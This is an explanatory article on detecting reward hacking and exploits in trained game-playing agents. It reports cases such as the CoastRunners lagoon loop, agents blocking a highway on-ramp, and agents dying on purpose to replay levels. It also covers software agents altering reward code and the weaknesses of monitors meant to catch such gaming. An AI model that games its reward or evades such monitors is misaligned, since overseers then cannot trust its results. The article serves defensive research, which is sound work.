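# Detecting exploits and unnatural play in trained game-playing agents

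## What counts as an exploit, and why the score does not reveal it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Games are good for training because they run fast, cost little and already have a score. They also contain loopholes, and an agent that plays millions of rounds tends to find them. An exploit is a specific strategy that gains score through a flaw in the reward, the rules or the game's code. Researchers have several tools for noticing exploits, from statistical alarms to human judges. They need these tools because a training chart shows a rising score both when an agent has found a loophole and when it has mastered the game.

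### A boat race

CoastRunners is a racing game in which boats follow a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. An agent playing it repeatedly observes the state of the game and chooses an action, such as steering left. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, written π in papers and usually implemented as a neural network. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one stretch of play, and an episode is a complete game, here one race.

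The rewards of a trajectory add up to its return. Most training methods discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a factor γ slightly below 1. Since both the game and the policy can involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, which training is meant to increase. Small repeatable rewards are a hazard because they can add up to more than a larger one-time reward. With γ = 0.99, a loop that gives one point at every step forever has a return of 100, while a single reward of 50 points that takes 100 steps to reach adds only about 18.

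OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loop of this kind. OpenAI had included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

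The points were the proxy reward, which is the score the agent trains on. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, in this case something like finishing position, and is often unavailable during training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. A proxy can be a game's built-in score, a formula that a researcher writes, or a model trained on human judgements, and agents have exploited all three. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

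### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Could a careful designer pick a proxy that no agent can hack? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Write P(π) for the expected proxy return of a policy and T(π) for its expected true return. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

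P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. In CoastRunners, π finishes the race and π′ circles in the lagoon. The definition allows ties, so a switch that raises the proxy return may leave the true return unchanged.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen can at most cancel out one of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It scores cleaning just the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards every room can also be hackable if its weights are too coarse. Giving 1 for each room is safe if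 the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. If it can choose at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. A policy that cleans the attic half the time, and nothing else, earns 0.5 under the proxy, while a policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

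This is an instance of a general theorem. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. Each policy is therefore a point in a space, and each reward function defines a direction in which return increases. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and any set of policies with volume contains two policies separated by such a step. Skalse and colleagues prove that on such a set two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that hardly ever act at random, because both of those sets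 have volume.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies that condition as a correction. The result offers little reassurance for training a neural network, because the network's action probabilities can shift by any small amount and so its policies are not confined to a finite list.

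Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even when they disagree only about behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. A pair can also be hackable without any agent having hacked it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but someone still has to examine what a particular agent does to learn whether it has gone wrong.

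### Where the flaw sits

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types, which show what kinds of mistake to look for. In a misweighting error, the designer has chosen the wrong weights; in an ontological error, the wrong measure; and in a scope error, too narrow a scope. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites the scheme.

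A reward has the wrong weights when it includes the right things in the wrong proportions. DQN, an influential early program for playing Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and +1 so that the same training settings would work across games with very different scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts for no more than a pellet. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. Their agent, trained on unclipped rewards, hunted ghosts and scored higher.

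The measure is wrong when the reward tracks a stand-in for what the designers care about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, describes a case from a StarCraft II benchmark of small battles, where a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, regenerate. The agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot them down again. Something similar happened in a 2021 competition for agents that play NetHack, a dungeon game whose goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

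A reward's scope is too narrow when it covers only some of the places, times or situations that matter. In a hide-and-seek game, also from the collection by Dharna and colleagues, the hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, but neither the reward nor the landscape kept them in the play area. They picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

A fourth source of trouble is the game's code. Pan and colleagues trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They replaced the usual reward with a "pacifist" one, for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and kept the game score as the true reward. The two rewards mostly rose together, because larger networks steered better, fired less, survived longer, and picked up points by passing checkpoints. But some agents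 found a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator keeps running, which let them continue to collect the survival reward.

Designers fix a bad reward by changing the reward, but a bug requires changing the game. The line between bad rewards and bugs is not sharp, and the hide-and-seek designers made both kinds of change, putting walls around the play area and adding a penalty for leaving it. The distinction is even less clear when the game is itself a neural network that has learned to imitate the original, because every error in the imitation then acts as a bug. One agent trained inside an imitation of the shooter Doom learned to move so that the monsters never fired, or so that their fireballs went out as they formed, which does not work in the real game.

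Bugs can also make good play look bad. In several Atari games, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an agent that played almost perfectly in a game with this bug, and notes that a weaker agent could get a higher reported score.

Checking that proxy and true reward rise and fall together is a weak test for faulty rewards. In experiments on game-playing and on traffic, epidemic and blood-glucose simulators, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even though the two rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. The correlation depends on which states a policy visits, so it can change as training changes the policy.

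### Strange play and exploitative play

Watching an agent for odd behaviour is not a reliable way to identify exploits either. Play is unnatural if human observers find it unlike a person's, whereas an exploit is defined by how the agent gets its score. Both natural and unnatural play occur with and without exploits.

| | Intended strategy | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Looks natural | A boat follows the course and finishes the race | A Road Runner agent dies on purpose to replay a level |
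| Looks unnatural | AlphaGo plays Move 37 | A boat circles in a lagoon to hit the same targets |

In the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Go players learn to make that move on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind recalls, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move has since become part of ordinary Go. The poker program Libratus also shocked its opponents in 2017. It would sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of 100, where an adventurous person might bet 150. Strong players had neglected such overbets because they associated them with bad players.

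A detector of unnatural play would have flagged AlphaGo and Libratus as well as the boat. AlphaGo and Libratus were winning, as their designers wanted, while the boat was not racing, but the strangeness of the moves does not show this difference. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place Move 37 and reward hacking on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and say that they have no objective way to tell them apart. They add that the researcher's aim matters. If a researcher only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise an Atari score well, finding a loophole is a sign of success.

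The top right cell of the table is harder to build a detector for. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that got itself killed on the first level of the Atari game Road Runner so that it could replay the level for more points. A single death looks like an ordinary mistake, so the exploit is visible only in the pattern over many episodes. Some cases are hard to classify as either cheating or good use of the rules. In *First return, then explore* (2020), agents playing Montezuma's Revenge, which has no penalty for losing a life, sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly.

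In early experiments on the StarCraft benchmark, rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over the units and did the fighting.

Montezuma's Revenge also has two loops that look much the same, and an observer would need to know the game well to tell which one is an exploit. The first room has a key that reappears after a while. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, found that when an agent carrying the key jumps from a rope onto a certain platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The agent can fetch another key and repeat this indefinitely without leaving the level. Some of their best agents instead move back and forth between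 the first room and its neighbour until the key returns. These agents use the keys to finish levels faster, and some levels cannot be completed without collecting that key several times. Mhammedi and Cohan treat the rope jump as a bug and wrote a filter that recognises the room and the movement, but they accept the waiting as a feature of the game.

### How to grade a detector

Most detectors give each trajectory, or each policy, an anomaly score, which measures how far the behaviour is from what the detector treats as normal. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that 100 trajectories include 10 exploits and a detector raises 14 alarms.

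| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No exploit | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 out of 14, or 57%. Recall is the share of real exploits that raise an alarm, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of exploit-free trajectories that raise an alarm, 6 out of 90, or about 7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.67.

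Precision depends heavily on how common exploits are. If the same 10 exploits were among 1,000 trajectories, the same detector would still catch 8 of them but would also raise about 66 false alarms. Precision would drop from 57% to 11%, even though recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more exploits, so researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random exploit above a random trajectory without one. Suppose two exploits have anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three trajectories without exploits have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The exploit has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower figure means the detector tends to score exploits below other trajectories.

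F1 needs more care than AUROC when bad cases are common in the test set. If 7 cases in 10 are bad, a detector that raises an alarm on every case has no skill, but its precision is 70% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Some papers also report the maximum F1 over all thresholds. This overstates a detector's performance, because picking the best threshold requires knowing in advance which cases are bad.

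## Comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent

Even without access to the true reward, a detector can identify when an agent behaves differently from one that people already trust. It puts both agents in the same situations and measures how far their behaviour differs. The trusted agent could be a program trained to imitate human players, a hand-written controller, or an earlier version of the agent being tested that people have watched and approved. Pan and colleagues proposed this comparison as a standard test in 2022, after finding that reward hacking can appear with very little warning.

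### Sudden shifts as agents improve

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for Riverraid and their traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. They trained agents on these rewards and varied the agents' abilities by changing network size, training length, how finely the agent could control its actions and how clearly it could observe its surroundings. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases the change came suddenly as the networks grew.

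Such a change occurs in one of the traffic tasks, where a few self-driving cars share a highway with simulated human drivers and cars on an on-ramp have to merge. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, while agents with larger networks learned to keep a car stopped on the ramp. The highway traffic then never has to slow down for merging cars, which raises the average speed, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never arrive.

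Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions. They are a problem for anyone who tests small agents first and extrapolates, since nothing in the small agents' driving suggests that a larger one will block the ramp. So each new agent needs its own check. The test they built for this purpose, Polynomaly, gives a detector one trusted policy and one unknown policy and asks for an anomaly score. The detector does not see the true reward. (Other detectors need no trusted policy and look for odd scores or action sequences during training.)

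### Measuring the distance between two policies

Polynomaly's baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at each measured step, record the state and the probability the policy gives to each action. They then feed the same state to the trusted policy and record its action probabilities, without ever having it play.

Call the two lists of probabilities p and q. One detector compares them with a Hellinger measure,

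H(p, q) = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²,

which runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists that share no possible action. (Many textbooks reserve the name "Hellinger distance" for the square root of this number.) Another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each list with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ).

With natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats and is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For continuous actions, such as how hard a car accelerates, integrals replace the sums.

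Suppose a boat can steer left, go straight or steer right. The unknown policy chooses these with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trusted policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The Hellinger measure is 1 − (√0.07 + √0.02 + √0.08), or about 0.31. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.29 nats. The policies disagree substantially by both measures, but neither measure shows which policy steers better.

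A run produces many such distances, and the detector has to combine them into one score. Two of the baselines take the mean, one with each distance measure. A third takes the range of the Hellinger distances, which is the largest minus the smallest. The mean can hide a brief exploit. If one of 27 measured steps scores 0.31 and the other 26 score 0.01, the mean is about 0.02, which could easily pass for noise, while the range is 0.30. But if an agent differs from the trusted policy by 0.31 at every step, the mean is 0.31 and the range is zero, so a detector that uses the range could miss a boat that misbehaves throughout the run.

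### How many bad policies the detectors caught

Pan and colleagues tested the three baselines on five sets of policies that they had labelled as acceptable or problematic. Four sets come from traffic tasks, either merging onto a highway or passing through a bottleneck. The fifth comes from the epidemic simulator, in which a policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions. None of the sets comes from a game. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

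| Task and type of faulty reward | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, too narrow a scope | 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong measure | 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong measure | 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

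Every detector drops below 60% on at least one task. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector does worse than guessing on the epidemic task, so it tended to place the problematic policies closer to the trusted one than the acceptable policies were. The range detector is the best of the three on both tasks where the reward tracks the wrong measure, and the worst on the other three. This pattern is useful only to someone who already knows what is wrong with the reward, and who would therefore probably fix the reward instead.

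The sets are also very small. In the first, 7 of the 10 policies are problematic, so the AUROC is computed from only 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, and the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% corresponds to one pair.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's maximum F1 over all thresholds, which can be compared with the F1 from simply flagging every policy. On the task where 7 of 10 policies are problematic, flagging every policy scores 0.824, the same as the best of the three detectors. On the bottleneck task, where 9 of 12 policies are problematic, it scores 0.857 and the best detectors score 0.900. The epidemic result is more convincing. Only 6 of the 13 policies there are problematic, so flagging every policy scores 0.632, while the range detector scores 0.923.

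The best-known later studies that reuse the simulators try to prevent reward hacking instead of detecting it, so they report true rewards and no AUROC for the labelled policies. They do offer an explanation for why comparing actions works so unevenly as a detection method.

### Small differences in action can add up

In a hypothetical race, a boat can drift off the course into a lagoon that it can't leave. The true reward is for staying on the course, but the proxy reward is higher in the lagoon. At each step on the course, a trusted boat has a 1% chance of drifting in by accident, and a new boat has a 2% chance. The Hellinger measure between their policies at each of these steps is about 0.0009, too small for any sensible threshold to catch. After 100 steps, however, the chance of being in the lagoon is 63% for the trusted boat and 87% for the new one. If the two policies steer identically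 in the lagoon, the distance between them there is zero, so the new boat's mean anomaly score falls the longer it stays.

This example follows a construction in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). Many training methods try to prevent reward hacking by penalizing a policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from those of a trusted policy. The paper uses the construction to prove that a large family of these penalties can fail, including those based on the Hellinger measure and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For any penalty in the family, there is an environment in which a policy gains enough proxy reward to outweigh the penalty and still earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

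In the glucose simulator, a more realistic case, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy penalizes the cost of the insulin. An agent can save money by giving slightly less each time. Each dose looks much like the trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

Action distance can also be large when nothing is wrong. A boat in mid-air cannot steer, so two policies could choose opposite directions there without affecting the race. The comparison also needs the trusted policy's action probabilities in every state the unknown policy reaches, including states unlike any in the trusted policy's training. A neural network will still output probabilities for those states, but there is little reason to treat them as a standard of good behaviour.

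If an episode consists of one decision, comparing actions is enough, because the action cannot affect any later state. Games are rarely like that.

### Comparing where the agents go

Laidlaw and colleagues begin with the question of what makes something a proxy in the first place. The definition by Skalse and colleagues, which asks whether raising the proxy return could ever lower the true return, excludes nearly every reward that people use. Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from the behaviour that designers have in mind when they write a reward. They call this behaviour the base policy, and it can be the same thing as a trusted policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, trained on the proxy, ends up with

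T(π) < T(π_base),

where T is the expected true return, as before.

By this definition, average speed is a reasonable proxy in the merging task because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally do. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the correlation can hold regardless of what happens when a car does. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues examined, the proxy and true reward correlated under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward below the base policy's level.

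This definition is easier to apply than the earlier one, but the verdict depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is weak, an agent could use a glitch in part of a game, play well enough elsewhere to beat the base policy, and not count as reward hacking, even though most people would call the glitch an exploit.

To compare where policies go, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which is the discounted visit count from the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, scaled so that all the counts add up to 1:

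μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all times t when the agent is in state s and takes action a.

It can be read as the share of its time that an agent spends on each combination of state and action. They then compare the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1.

Suppose a trusted boat spends 98% of its time on the course and 2% in the lagoon, while a new boat spends 10% on the course and 90% in the lagoon. Treating each place as a single state, the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is 0.1²/0.98 + 0.9²/0.02 − 1, or about 39.5. If the trusted boat spent only 0.2% of its time in the lagoon, χ² would rise to about 404. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure that averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' shares, would rise only from 3.2 to 5.3. The chi-squared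 divergence is therefore much more sensitive to an agent that spends its time where the trusted policy almost never goes.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

In most games there are far too many states to count visits one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' recordings apart. For each state and action, it outputs a number d, which should be high if the pair looks typical of the new policy and low if it looks typical of the base policy. Training minimises

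E_π[ln(1 + e^(−d))] + E_base[ln(1 + e^d)],

where the first average runs over the new policy's visits and the second over the base policy's visits.

If the new policy visits a pair with frequency μ_π and the base policy visits it with frequency μ_base, the pair contributes μ_π ln(1 + e^(−d)) + μ_base ln(1 + e^d) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives e^d = μ_π/μ_base. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies, without anyone having to count visits. In the first lagoon example, d would be ln(0.9/0.02), about 3.8, in the lagoon and about −2.3 on the course. Averaging e^d − 1 over the new policy's visits then gives χ².

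Laidlaw and colleagues use the discriminator during training. After each batch of play, they reduce the proxy reward by a penalty that grows with e^d, so the agent gains less from visiting states that the base policy seldom visits. The table shows the median true reward of the resulting policies over five runs, where higher is better. Each of the last two rows gives the better result from the chi-squared and KL penalties. The tomato game is a small grid world in which a robot waters plants. The robot can exploit the proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

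| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty for different visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevent the collapse seen in the second row. But in the epidemic and glucose simulators, agents with the action penalty do no better than the base policy, within noise, while agents with the visit penalty improve on it. This suggests that visits distinguish harmful changes from useful ones better than actions do. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

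The same discriminator could work as a detector, without the penalty. Given recordings from two policies, it would return their overall divergence and a value of d for every moment of play, so a reviewer would know which parts to watch first. It would not need the trusted policy's action probabilities, so recordings of human players would be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues do not test it as a detector, so its precision and recall are unknown.

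*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also offers some evidence that the discriminator can miss things. Agents trained with the visit penalty still went to places the base policy never reached, where the penalty should in theory be unlimited. The discriminator had received only a few updates per round and underestimated the ratio, and training it more thoroughly made such visits much less common. In the epidemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no unvisited places for any policy, but the paper warns that it may have missed rare events. More data helps slowly, because apart from a fixed term, the paper's bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples. Halving that part of the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

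The paper's main proposal is to stop relying on one particular proxy. It considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting agents had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, and reports which weights would hurt a given policy most. A designer can use those weights to see which part of the reward the policy is best placed to exploit. (Another use of a reference policy is to repair the reward itself with the help of human preferences.)

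### A better player also looks different

All of these methods can flag better play as suspicious, because a new agent is usually trained to play better than the trusted agent, and it cannot play better without playing differently. For example, a detector that used a program imitating human players as the trusted agent would have flagged move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which was unusual but strong.

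Laidlaw and colleagues have a partial answer, in the form of a bound on how much the true reward must have improved. Let P and T be the expected proxy and true returns, scaled by 1 − γ so that they are averages per step, and let σ_P and σ_T be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

(T(π) − T(π_base))/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(P(π) − P(π_base))/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy earns more true reward than the trusted one. An agent can therefore behave differently from the trusted agent and still pass, provided its proxy reward is sufficiently higher. Say the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1. The square root is then 0.6, so a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. For the boat, with the same correlation and a χ² of 39.5, the proxy would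 have to rise by about 3.8 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

The bound can show that an agent is not exploiting its reward, but it cannot show that an agent is, because a negative right-hand side is inconclusive. It also requires a value for r, which is hard to estimate without the true reward. A more serious limit for games is that the bound covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. If the trusted agent never gets past the first level, the bound does not cover an agent that reaches the second, even if that agent used no exploit.

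*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests the objection directly in an actual game. In Wordle, a player tries to find a hidden word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The players were versions of a small language model choosing from 156 words. The true reward was for solving the puzzle in few guesses, while the flawed proxy rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones.

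The experiment began with 2,000 recorded games by a trusted player that made 15% of its guesses at random. To compare a new player with it, each recorded game receives a weight w, found by dividing the new player's probability for each guess by the probability with which the recording policy made it, and multiplying the results over the game. The overlap score is the effective sample size as a share of the n games,

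(Σw)² / (n Σw²).

The score is 1 if every game has the same weight and close to 0 if a handful of games carry nearly all the weight. With enough games, it approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is now the divergence between the two players' complete games. The score therefore belongs to the same family as the measure used by Laidlaw and colleagues. The experimenter set a threshold of 0.05 in advance. The last column of the table gives the share of a player's guesses that the trusted player would make only through its random exploration.

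| New player | Overlap score | Guesses the trusted player would hardly ever make |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained with slightly different settings, about equally good | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy but did not learn to exploit it | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both proxy and true reward | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better at the game | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three players that exploit the proxy | 0.00 | 15–16% |

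The overlap score flagged all three exploiters. One would have been easy to miss because it solved 64.5% of its games, against 58% for the trusted player, though it took longer to solve them and earned less true reward. The much better player also fell below the threshold, even though its true reward was about twice the trusted player's, while the player that had become worse at everything stayed above it.

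The exploiters had even lower scores than the good player. To test whether this reflected anything beyond their distance from the trusted player, the experimenter made one of the harmless players less random until its weights varied about as much as those of the exploiter with the high solve rate. This control played better than the trusted player. The experimenter then computed six statistics from the weights for both players. Four of them tended to single out the exploiter, and the overlap score separated the two players perfectly. But none of the six met a condition set beforehand, which was to correlate clearly more strongly with the gap between proxy and true reward than with distance. The overlap score came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 against the required 0.50. Even that figure is doubtful, because the estimate of the gap used the same unstable weights.

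The last column of the table looks more promising. The much better player mostly chose words that were also plausible choices for the trusted player, but it picked better among them. The exploiters more often chose words that the trusted player would rarely try. If the same difference appears elsewhere, it would help to answer the objection, since a detector could allow new preferences among familiar actions and flag unfamiliar ones.

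The evidence for this method is thin so far. It comes from one small model and a single run, and all the exploiters learned from the same flawed proxy. Seven attempts to produce an exploiter through reinforcement learning failed, so the experimenter taught the model the exploit by having it imitate a script that collected yellow tiles. The method would misjudge an honest player with unusual tastes or an exploiter that uses only ordinary moves, but nobody has yet built either. The Road Runner agent that dies on purpose to replay a level may be close to such an exploiter, because any one of its deaths could have happened to a trusted player.

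## Monitoring scores and action sequences during training

A developer who has no trusted agent to compare a new agent with, and no recordings of one, still has the training log, which contains every action the new agent took and every reward it received. A monitor can learn from the log what ordinary episodes look like and flag later episodes that differ. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built such a monitor from six detectors, each aimed at a different kind of reward hacking. They posted the work in July 2025, rewrote it in January 2026 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The main detection figures stayed the same throughout, but the explanation of where they came from changed.

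### Two detectors that need the true reward

Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so someone has to supply a true reward first. For the Atari games, the researchers wrote a weighted formula for it that included task completion.

The ratio detector divides the proxy reward by the true reward. Its baseline is the median of this ratio over normal episodes. It tracks the ratio through each new episode in windows of a tenth of the episode's length or ten steps, whichever is longer. For example, if a boat that races properly earns 20 points for each percent of the course it covers, a boat that earns 2,000 points in a lagoon while covering one percent has a ratio 100 times as high. The detector raises an alarm when the KL divergence between the current ratio and the baseline exceeds 0.3. This rule is incomplete as published, because KL divergence compares two probability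 distributions and a median is a single number. The ratio is also undefined when the true reward is zero, which is the most blatant case of hacking.

The correlation detector computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sliding window of 50 steps. It estimates the expected correlation from early training and raises an alarm when

ρ_expected − ρ_current > 0.5.

If the rewards had a correlation of 0.9 early on, the alarm sounds when the correlation drops below 0.4. This detector can miss changes that the ratio detector detects. If a boat starts earning 100 points per percent of the course instead of 20, but still earns them steadily as it advances, the correlation stays at 1 while the ratio goes up fivefold. The correlation is also undefined when either reward is constant throughout the window, and a reward for finishing position is constant for nearly the whole race.

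### Three detectors for odd rewards and altered code

The other four detectors work without the true reward. One looks for signs that an agent has tampered with its reward signal. It summarises each episode's rewards in ten numbers, including their mean, variance and trend, the largest jump, and the count of jumps bigger than three standard deviations. It then passes these numbers to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding anomalies.

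An isolation forest is a collection of random trees. Each tree picks one of the ten numbers at random, splits the episodes into two groups at a random value, and goes on splitting the groups until every episode is alone. An episode with strange rewards tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If h is the average number of splits an episode takes across the trees, and c is the average to expect for a data set of that size, the anomaly score is

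s = 2^(−h/c).

For trees built on 256 episodes, c is about 10.2. An episode that takes 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes three scores 0.82. Shihab and colleagues set the alarm at the 90th percentile of scores in the training data, so it flags one training episode in ten even if no agent has tampered with anything.

Another detector looks for implausibly high or low scores. It finds the quartiles Q1 and Q3 of earlier scores, which enclose the middle half, and flags any score above Q3 + 3(Q3 − Q1) or below Q1 − 3(Q3 − Q1). If half of all scores lie between 900 and 1,100, the limits are 300 and 1,700. The CoastRunners boat scored 20 percent above human players, and a score 20 percent above a typical 1,000 would be well within these limits. But the detector would flag the score of a nearly perfect Atari player after the bug that subtracts a million points.

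The integrity detector compares checksums, short codes that change if a file is altered, and traces the program's calls to the operating system to find unauthorised access to the functions that compute the reward. A boat circling in a lagoon doesn't tamper with those functions, so this detector won't catch it. The detector is more useful for agents that can edit files, because their actions may not reveal whether an edit affected the reward. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged 40 trajectories from software agents without any record of how the reward was produced. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

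### Why a loop can look normal

The last detector models sequences of three actions. From normal episodes, it estimates the probability of each action given the two before it, P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁). The perplexity of a new episode with N actions is

PPL = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁)),

which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A perplexity of 3 means that the actions were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among three equally likely ones. The detector raises an alarm when the perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes.

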